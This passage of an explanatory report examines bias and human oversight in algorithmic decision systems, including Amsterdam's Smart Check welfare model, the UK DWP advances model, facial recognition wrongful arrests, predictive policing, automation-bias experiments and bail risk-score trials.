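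Better enforcement would not fix the audits' measurements. The city's guidance describes vendors giving auditors data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues read its worked example as merging all of the data. An audit of pymetrics that merged data this way would have reported every racial group above the four-fifths line.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam voluntarily went much further than New York requires. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers did by hand. Officials knew about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and wanted to show that a fair system was possible. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project from the inside, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an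 unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of tests that journalists ran with the city's help.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and limited it to 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not nationality, sex or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and to save €2.4 million a year.

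A council of benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city opposed the project from the start. It argued in 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. Its criticism led officials to drop several variables, including age, but they kept the model.

To check for bias, the city had to decide what bias was. Four common measures give these results for the first version of the model:

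| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. Such conflicts can arise outside Amsterdam too, because no imperfect model can equalise every measure at once when the groups' true rates of faulty applications differ. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with 100 faulty applications in the first and 200 in the second. A model catches half of the faulty applications in each group, and half of its flags are right in each. In the first group it makes 50 correct flags and 50 false ones, so it flags 50 of 900 blameless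 people, or 5.6%. In the second it makes 100 of each, so it flags 100 of 800 blameless people, or 12.5%. A flag is equally likely to be right in either group, yet blameless people in the second are more than twice as likely to face an investigation.

In Amsterdam, nobody could be sure what share of each group's applications truly merited investigation. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications were labelled as worth investigating, but city staff assigned those labels, and the city admitted that they involved subjective judgement. If staff had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the model would reproduce that bias, and the test would understate it because it relied on the same labels.

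The city chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones.

The data team then reweighted the training data. Among past applications labelled worth investigating, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. Among applications that staff had cleared, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the data, and the nationality gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap between full-time parents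 and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew.

Then, in the summer of 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications.

| | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, earlier applications | Little difference | Men |
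| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had reversed, and the model flagged more people than caseworkers did while being hardly better than them at finding applications that warranted flagging. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in normal operation. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it. If 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men (rates invented to give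 a 22% gap), a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in five even with no underlying bias. A longer pilot would have helped settle this, and project staff wanted another year.

Amsterdam is one of very few places where anyone measured caseworkers' screening before introducing a model to replace it. But accounts conflict on whether the two could be compared during the pilot, when the comparison mattered most. Lighthouse Reports write that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with, while according to the Pulitzer Center account, a person reviewed the same applications. Measurements taken before the pilot show that caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch citizens. When the city dropped the model, Smart Check, it returned to screening by those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that this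 was also a decision. As of mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias in the human process.

### A British model that stayed in use

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept using a model with larger gaps than the one Amsterdam set out to correct. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The model scores each request, and an employee approves or refuses the high-risk ones. In the year to March 2025, the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

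DWP's own assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often an employee then refused the advance. A referral counts as correct if the employee refused the advance.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
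| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |

The baseline is people aged 35 to 44 for the age groups and UK nationals for the last row. For claimants under 25, the extra referrals found extra fraud. The model referred far more claimants aged 55 to 65 and was right about them less often. Suppose it refers 2% of 35-to-44-year-olds and 40% of those referrals are correct (invented figures). Then it wrongly refers 1.2% of that group and 4.3% of the older one, which is 3.6 times the rate. Non-UK nationals also fare badly by the measure Amsterdam chose. Their referrals are as accurate as those of UK nationals, but the model refers them 2.27 times as often, so it wrongly refers them about 2.3 times as often.

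The department nonetheless found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and promised to retrain the model. Its best argument is that a wrong referral does little damage. Honest claimants whom the model refers wait a median of one day longer for their money, and nobody visits their home. This harm is much milder than that caused by Robodebt or the Dutch repayments. But the median doesn't show how long the longest waits are, and people ask for an advance because they need money quickly.

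To guard against automation bias, the department also hides the score from employees, does not tell them that the model sent them the case, and mixes some low-risk requests in with the high-risk ones. Their refusals are therefore better evidence of fraud than they would be if every file arrived marked "high risk".

According to DWP, the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. This figure does not show whether the model does better than experienced staff choosing whom to check. The assessment also does not state what share of referrals is correct. If 3% of all requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times as effective as random selection would still be wrong in more than nine referrals out of ten.

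Race and sex are missing because too few of the people whom the model referred had answered the department's equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's complaint that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that the IMA was satisfied, from confidential data, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its first version still flagged foreigners more often, because other facts about a person can stand in for nationality.

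Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to select people for fraud checks and refused to give journalists the model's code, inputs or recent fairness tests, according to Lighthouse Reports. The agency stopped using the model after the Swedish data protection authority opened a case in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The data protection authority then closed the case.

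### Arrests after a facial recognition match

In August 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. Police had run grainy surveillance images through facial recognition software, which matched them to Dillon. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph from a line-up, and a judge issued a warrant. Licence-plate cameras had no record of his car near the scene.

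Dillon is suing the police, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) statement *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) accuses them of concealing evidence that he could not have committed the crime. It counts him among 15 people known to have suffered such an arrest in the United States. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, lists the case of Christopher Gatlin in Missouri, who spent over 16 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in 2024. Kimberlee Williams lost her job after her arrest and was still trying to recover five years later, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. ACLU of Maryland names nine states where police are known to have made such arrests.

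The fifteen known cases are a minimum, because police do not always tell defendants that software first suggested their name. An error rate cannot be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many searches American police run or how many lead to the right person. The cases also do not show that detectives would have arrested fewer innocent people without the software, since mistaken eyewitnesses were sending people to prison long before facial recognition existed.

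The software changes how police come to suspect someone. Dillon had no connection with Jacksonville Beach, and a detective working from local tips would have had no reason to think of him. The line-up added less evidence than it seemed to, because software had already searched a large collection of photographs for the face most like the suspect's. The police then asked a witness who remembered the suspect whether that face looked familiar. A witness is very likely to pick an innocent man who was chosen for his resemblance to the suspect. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, another wrongly arrested man, the Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match followed by such a line-up without independent evidence.

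### Why large databases produce false matches

Tests of facial recognition software often measure how well it can tell whether two photographs show the same person. Suppose the software wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in 100,000. If a detective uses it to search a database of 10 million people for a culprit, the software will return about 100 strangers. At most one person in the database is the culprit, and if the culprit isn't in it, every match is wrong.

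In general, a search of *N* photographs with a false match rate of *f* returns *Nf* strangers on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

A stricter threshold reduces *f*. At one false match in 10 million, the search still returns one stranger on average and has a 63% chance of returning at least one. With a blurry picture, a threshold that strict will often exclude the culprit too. Many police systems therefore return a ranked list of the closest faces and leave the choice to an officer. In a bigger database, the closest innocent look-alike will tend to resemble the person in the picture more. In 2020 Detroit's police chief estimated that the software used alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time.

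British police use live facial recognition cameras in the street to compare passers-by with much shorter lists of wanted people, called watchlists. When the National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, tested the software used by London's Metropolitan Police in 2023, it found about one false alert per 60,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 people, and about one per 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000.

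The force now uses a stricter threshold and gets better results. Between September 2024 and September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave about 2,000 alerts, of which ten, or roughly one in 200, were false. That is a far lower proportion than for most fraud models. Eight of the ten people falsely matched were Black. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant, but assuming 40% of the people scanned were Black, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 80 times. Biased software could cause the imbalance, but so could a watchlist with many Black faces on it, which gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

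Searches made after a crime have produced much worse figures. The same laboratory tested the software behind the UK's Police National Database, which holds millions of custody photographs, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At one setting, the software wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people who were not in the database. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in tests.

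Police leaders already knew about the problem. According to documents obtained by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, they ordered forces to raise the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. After forces complained that they were losing leads, the leaders reversed the order. The software stayed the same throughout, so the number of innocent people it matched depended on the threshold the police chose.

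Comparable figures from American police forces are hard to find. The best-known US evidence comes from laboratory tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, which found in 2019 that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Those algorithms are now old, and the best and worst of them differed widely even then. When only seven wrongful arrests were known, Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, noted that nearly all of the people arrested were Black. Such error rates would produce that pattern, but so would police searching for Black suspects more often.

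### How often predictive policing was right

Software that predicts where crime will happen is easier to score, because each prediction either comes true or does not. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. The company's program is the one that seemed prone to runaway feedback in simulations with Oakland data. Each prediction named a type of crime, a small area and a police shift. Because a patrol might have prevented a predicted crime, the journalists looked only at predictions for places that officers had not patrolled.

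Fewer than 100 of the predictions matched a crime that someone later reported, a hit rate below 0.5%. The rate was about 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and about 0.1% for burglary. Some crimes go unreported, so the true rates may be a little higher.

Serious crime is rare in any one place, so even with a rate of 0.6%, the software might have been several times more accurate than chance. In a town with 600 such areas and one robbery or assault a day, an area picked at random would be right for a whole day about 0.17% of the time. Even so, an officer following the software would visit about 170 areas for each robbery or assault. Officers in Plainfield seem to have hardly used the predictions, which limited both the benefit and the harm.

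Comparing the software's predictions with chance is also too easy a test, because officers already know which streets have the most robberies and can map last year's crimes with little effort. To find out whether the software improved on either, someone would have had to record where officers would have gone without it.

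## Laboratory experiments on how people use machine advice

Experimenters can record how people decide without software, which nobody did in Plainfield. They give some participants a machine's advice, and give others no advice or the same advice from a person. Participants are assigned at random, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the advice. Many of these experiments test whether a human reviewer catches the machine's mistakes, as lawmakers assume when they require human oversight. If reviewers rarely catch them, Green has a stronger case that such rules lend legitimacy to flawed systems.

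Researchers measure automation bias in two ways, which explains some of the apparent contradictions in their results. Some count how often people follow wrong advice from a machine. Others count only how much more often people follow wrong advice from a machine than the same advice from a human expert. A caseworker who believes any confident advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person, counts as biased under the first measure but not the second.

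### Officials and stereotypes

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used the second measure in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, which had 605 participants, those given the algorithm's prediction followed it no more than those given the expert's.

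The second experiment repeated this with 904 people and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants accepted a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call following advice when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence". It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

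Selective adherence can make decisions discriminatory even when the software treats both groups equally. Suppose a system wrongly marks 100 of 1,000 majority teachers and 100 of 1,000 minority teachers as poor performers. Reviewers overrule 50 of the mistakes about majority teachers but only 30 of those about minority teachers. The remaining errors harm 50 majority teachers and 70 minority teachers, but an auditor who examined only the software's output would find no bias.

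In the third experiment, 1,345 Dutch civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then very recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the scandal could also have helped them guess the experiment's purpose, and people tend to behave well when they know what a researcher is looking for.

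In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers selectively trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement. Officers who do this would catch many of the software's mistakes, but they would also ignore it when it was right and they were wrong.

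### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much more deference in hiring. Its 528 participants, recruited online, chose candidates for jobs in 16 occupations from the résumés of equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. A simulated AI recommended some of them, and the researchers controlled which race it favoured and how strongly.

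In a hiring experiment, people who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. According to HR Dive, those with a moderately biased AI favoured the same group it did, and those with a severely biased AI made choices only slightly less biased than its recommendations. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that the latter group picked the AI's preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time. It also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without human review.

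Because the candidates were equally qualified, following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. The discrimination was visible only in the overall pattern of choices, which a recruiter filling one vacancy at a time might never notice. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers let this kind of bias through, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a plainly unqualified candidate because a machine recommended one.

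Wilson and colleagues based the simulated bias on estimates of racial bias in real AI systems, but audits of language models have produced conflicting results about how large that bias is and whom it favours. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan found that models often ranked résumés with White-associated names above those with Black-associated ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on paired résumés with different names, using 24,024 pairs per model for race. Only the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White-coded names. Its gap of 2.12 percentage points was almost the same as the economists Kline, Rose and Walters had found among human employers. Some of the other models favoured Black-coded names. However, a commercial screening product may behave differently from its underlying model, and other details in an application can also reveal someone's race.

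Small gaps like these can depend on how the auditor asks the question. Vohra and Ravikiran tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

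Recruiters may also read a model's summary of a résumé instead of a score. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four older or smaller models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, changing only the applicant's name. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same. The sentence assessing the applicant's fit for the job varied slightly with the name, mostly in a few extreme cases, and no group was consistently worse off. This variation is unfair to individual applicants, but it would be missed both by an audit that compares group averages and by a recruiter, who sees only the summary written for the applicant's real name.

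### Professionals with money at stake

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who do this kind of work (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The study began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, the "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to repay someone who had lent them money. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. They also trained a "fair" version without those two inputs.

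Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, as if hiring or lending money. Some decided alone, and others had help from one of the two models. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals made little use of either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, and on average they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

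But the discriminatory, generic model still influenced the professionals. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those who used the fair model favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. Users followed it just as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. The professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices to the same extent whether they used the fair model, the generic model or no model.

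Even weak influence from software can produce a large gap if it always favors the same group. Suppose recruiters choose between an equally good man and woman 1,000 times, and the software always grades the man higher. If the recruiters follow it 55% of the time, they hire 550 men and 450 women. Women's selection rate is then only 82% of men's, just above the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact, even though the recruiters appear to exercise vigorous oversight by overruling the software in almost half of the cases.

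In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Reviewers seldom find out how a rejected applicant would have performed, so they may not learn from experience alone which advice to distrust.

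### Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

In military settings, both trusting and distrusting a machine have led to deaths. In 2003 faulty automated identification contributed to two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin.

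In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from its visible features. An AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep or change their own answer, and they changed it 23% of the time.

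Among participants who received AI advice, those with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers most often, an estimated 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, the drop among those with the most knowledge and experience is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0-to-1 scale of AI knowledge and experience, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

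Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right and most participants were bad at the task. In practice rounds without a time limit, they got 53% right, barely better than chance. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser, so much of what looks like over-reliance here may have been sensible.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences in skill, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The paper's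 headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training in decision-making and AI probably helped, but they acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Background knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is a reason to doubt that AI lessons made the difference. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly responded to this information. The cadets treated AI and human advisers about the same.

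The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and counts this as algorithm aversion. The figure is probably much too high, because the totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. However, the participants were cadets rather than serving officers, and their reward was a few bonus points in a course. The researchers recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and late-career officers.

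### Why the results differ

| Participants | Situation | How often they went along with the AI | If they had ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants (Wilson and colleagues) | Severely biased AI, equally qualified candidates | About 90% | About 50% |
| Hiring and banking professionals (Gaudeul and colleagues) | AI graded one applicant two steps higher | About 55% | About 50% |
| Young civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | AI was wrong about an aircraft | About 18% | About 0% |
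| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | AI was wrong about an aircraft | About 8% | About 0% |

The last column makes a rough comparison possible. The AI moved about 40 decisions in 100 in the first row, 5 in the second, 18 in the third and 8 in the fourth. (The figure for the second row is especially rough, because an applicant with a better grade may also have looked better to someone who ignored the AI.)

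The first row most likely differs from the rest because of what participants could see for themselves. In the hiring experiment, nothing in the résumés contradicted the AI. In the aircraft experiment, a participant who looked carefully at the wings and tail could see that the advice was wrong. Wilson said that people accepted the AI's bias unless it was obvious. If this explanation is right, reviewers are much better at catching a blatant error in one file than a slight bias across a thousand.

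The order of the judgements may also matter. Everyone in the aircraft experiments had to answer before seeing the advice, and people are often reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. The professionals had stated their own preferences before they saw any applicants, which may have had a similar effect.

In the nine-country survey, more skilled participants relied less on AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after the advice more than 25% of the time, while those who got every round right did so 18% of the time. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduced it. A caseworker with eight minutes per file is under time pressure and may have to answer to a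 manager who mainly counts finished files.

The aircraft experiments may understate the problem because the advice was right only about half of the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a tool has been right for six months, checking it feels like a waste of time. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for people to develop a habit of not checking. However, real officials can consult a colleague, request another document or worry about a complaint, and any of these could make them more careful than a survey participant. Only trials inside working institutions can measure the net effect.

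### Which remedies helped

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. Selten and colleagues explained the recommendations to only some of the police officers in their study and found no effect on trust. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone with a model could see how it had graded each characteristic, so a user of the generic model could see that an applicant had gained points for being a man. The discrimination still carried over into users' decisions. Since all of these users saw the explanations, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without them.

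Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had more success with explanations in 2023. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve. By that standard, the explanation "high risk because of employment pattern" is of little use to a caseworker. A list of the three employers with links to the payslips would be more useful, because the caseworker could find the mistake in a minute.

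Making people think before they see the advice also seems to work. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them least. The aircraft experiments cannot confirm the benefit of deciding first, because all their participants did so. Deciding first also takes time, and an agency that bought software to get through files faster may be unwilling to have staff assess each one unaided first.

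Wilson and colleagues tested a way to reduce reviewers' own prejudices. Before screening any résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links racial groups with ideas such as high or low status. They were 13% more likely than participants who did not take the test first to select candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job. Because the test and the screening were part of the same study, the result does not show whether the effect would last for months.

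## Field trials and natural experiments that compare machine-aided and human decisions

Even if a system makes mistakes and the people checking it miss some of them, it is still an improvement if those people made more mistakes on their own. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides, often within minutes, whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge can err by jailing someone who would have come back to court, or by releasing someone who doesn't. Research that Mullainathan summarises found that judges jail many low-risk people while releasing high-risk ones, and that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

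### Simulated gains in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on hundreds of thousands of arrests in New York City. The model used a defendant's age, charges and criminal record to predict whether that person would miss a court date if released, the only risk New York law let judges consider. In a simulation, jailing people strictly in order of predicted risk cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. Racial disparities could fall at the same time.

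One objection is that nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that is not in the file, such as a threat made in court. Released defendants whose files look the same are then a poor guide to what that person would have done.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges. Cases are assigned to New York's judges more or less at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80 out of a similar 100. The researchers use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and count them as jailed. That leaves 80 released defendants whose behaviour is on record, and the researchers can compare them with the strict judge's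 80. The model was much better than the strict judges at choosing whom to jail.

This comparison can test only the model's choice of extra people to jail, not its choice of whom to release. For the headline figures, the researchers had to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and they checked how wrong those estimates would have to be to erase the gain. None of the judges saw a score, so the paper is strong evidence that judges predict badly but doesn't show whether scores would improve their decisions.

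### What judges did with real scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people convicted of non-violent felonies, aiming to keep the lowest-risk quarter out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, treated this as a natural experiment. They compared sentencing before and after the change, and defendants just above and below the cutoff for the state's recommendation of leniency.

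Judges responded to the scores by giving shorter sentences to people with low ones and longer sentences to people with high ones, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in either reoffending or imprisonment. Age partly explains this. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who ignored a 19-year-old's score had therefore not necessarily misjudged the risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Racial disparities did not clearly change across the state, but they appeared to grow in the courts that relied on the scores most.

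A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is better evidence than a natural experiment on whether a risk score helps, because in a natural experiment other things may have changed too. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, be arrested again or commit a new violent offence. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. For two and a half years, the court saw the PSA in a random half of cases.

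Randomisation also gets around the selective labels problem. Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 750 in each without cash bail. Of those released, 150 miss court in the half without scores and 140 in the half with them. The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released. So in the half with scores, the 250 who had to post bail must include about ten more of those people, and about ten fewer people who would have come to court. The judge has made about 20 fewer mistakes with scores, although nobody knows how many of the 250 in either half would have missed court.

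*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020; published in a statistics journal in 2023) found that the PSA had little overall effect in the preliminary data. The PSA may have made the judge more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. It made no substantial difference to racial disparities.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reanalysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. Having the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not detectably change how often the judge made mistakes. The paper also estimated that the PSA alone would have imposed cash bail on many more harmless people than the judge did, and that this problem would have been worst for non-white defendants. Llama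 3, an open language model of the time, was also too harsh when given the same facts.

Which errors matter more depends partly on values. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable to the PSA alone if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongful release. For violent offences the threshold is 0.35, because only 5% of defendants were later arrested for one.

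*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from a newer trial of the same tool. The trial covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties and again randomized whether the judge saw the PSA.

| Share of defendants | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | About 64% | About 65% |
| Judge released without cash bail, PSA not shown | 75% | 18% |
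| Judge released without cash bail, PSA shown | 74% | 24% |

The PSA recommended release about equally often in Wisconsin and Utah, but it was harsher than the Wisconsin judge and far more lenient than the Utah judges. Utah's judges decide from paperwork alone, mainly a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. That may explain some of the gap, and local custom probably explains a lot of it.

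Showing Utah's judges the PSA led them to release about five more people in every hundred. Whether that was an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against new crimes. Imai and colleagues compared decisions made with and without the PSA under many different weights. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often the decisions made with the PSA were better. For some weights, they could not tell from the data which decisions were better.

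### A child-protection score in Colorado

The best evidence of a realised benefit comes from child protection. In one large Colorado county, a team of about five social workers reads each report about a child, looks up the family's history and decides whether to send an investigator. The teams have minutes per case and investigate about 30% of reports. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave the teams risk scores for randomly selected households from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children. The February 2026 version of the study was still a working paper.

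The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. Even a child with a score of 20 has a 48% chance of removal. The model summarises family history that workers could mostly look up themselves, and it does not use information about the current allegation. Workers could ignore the score.

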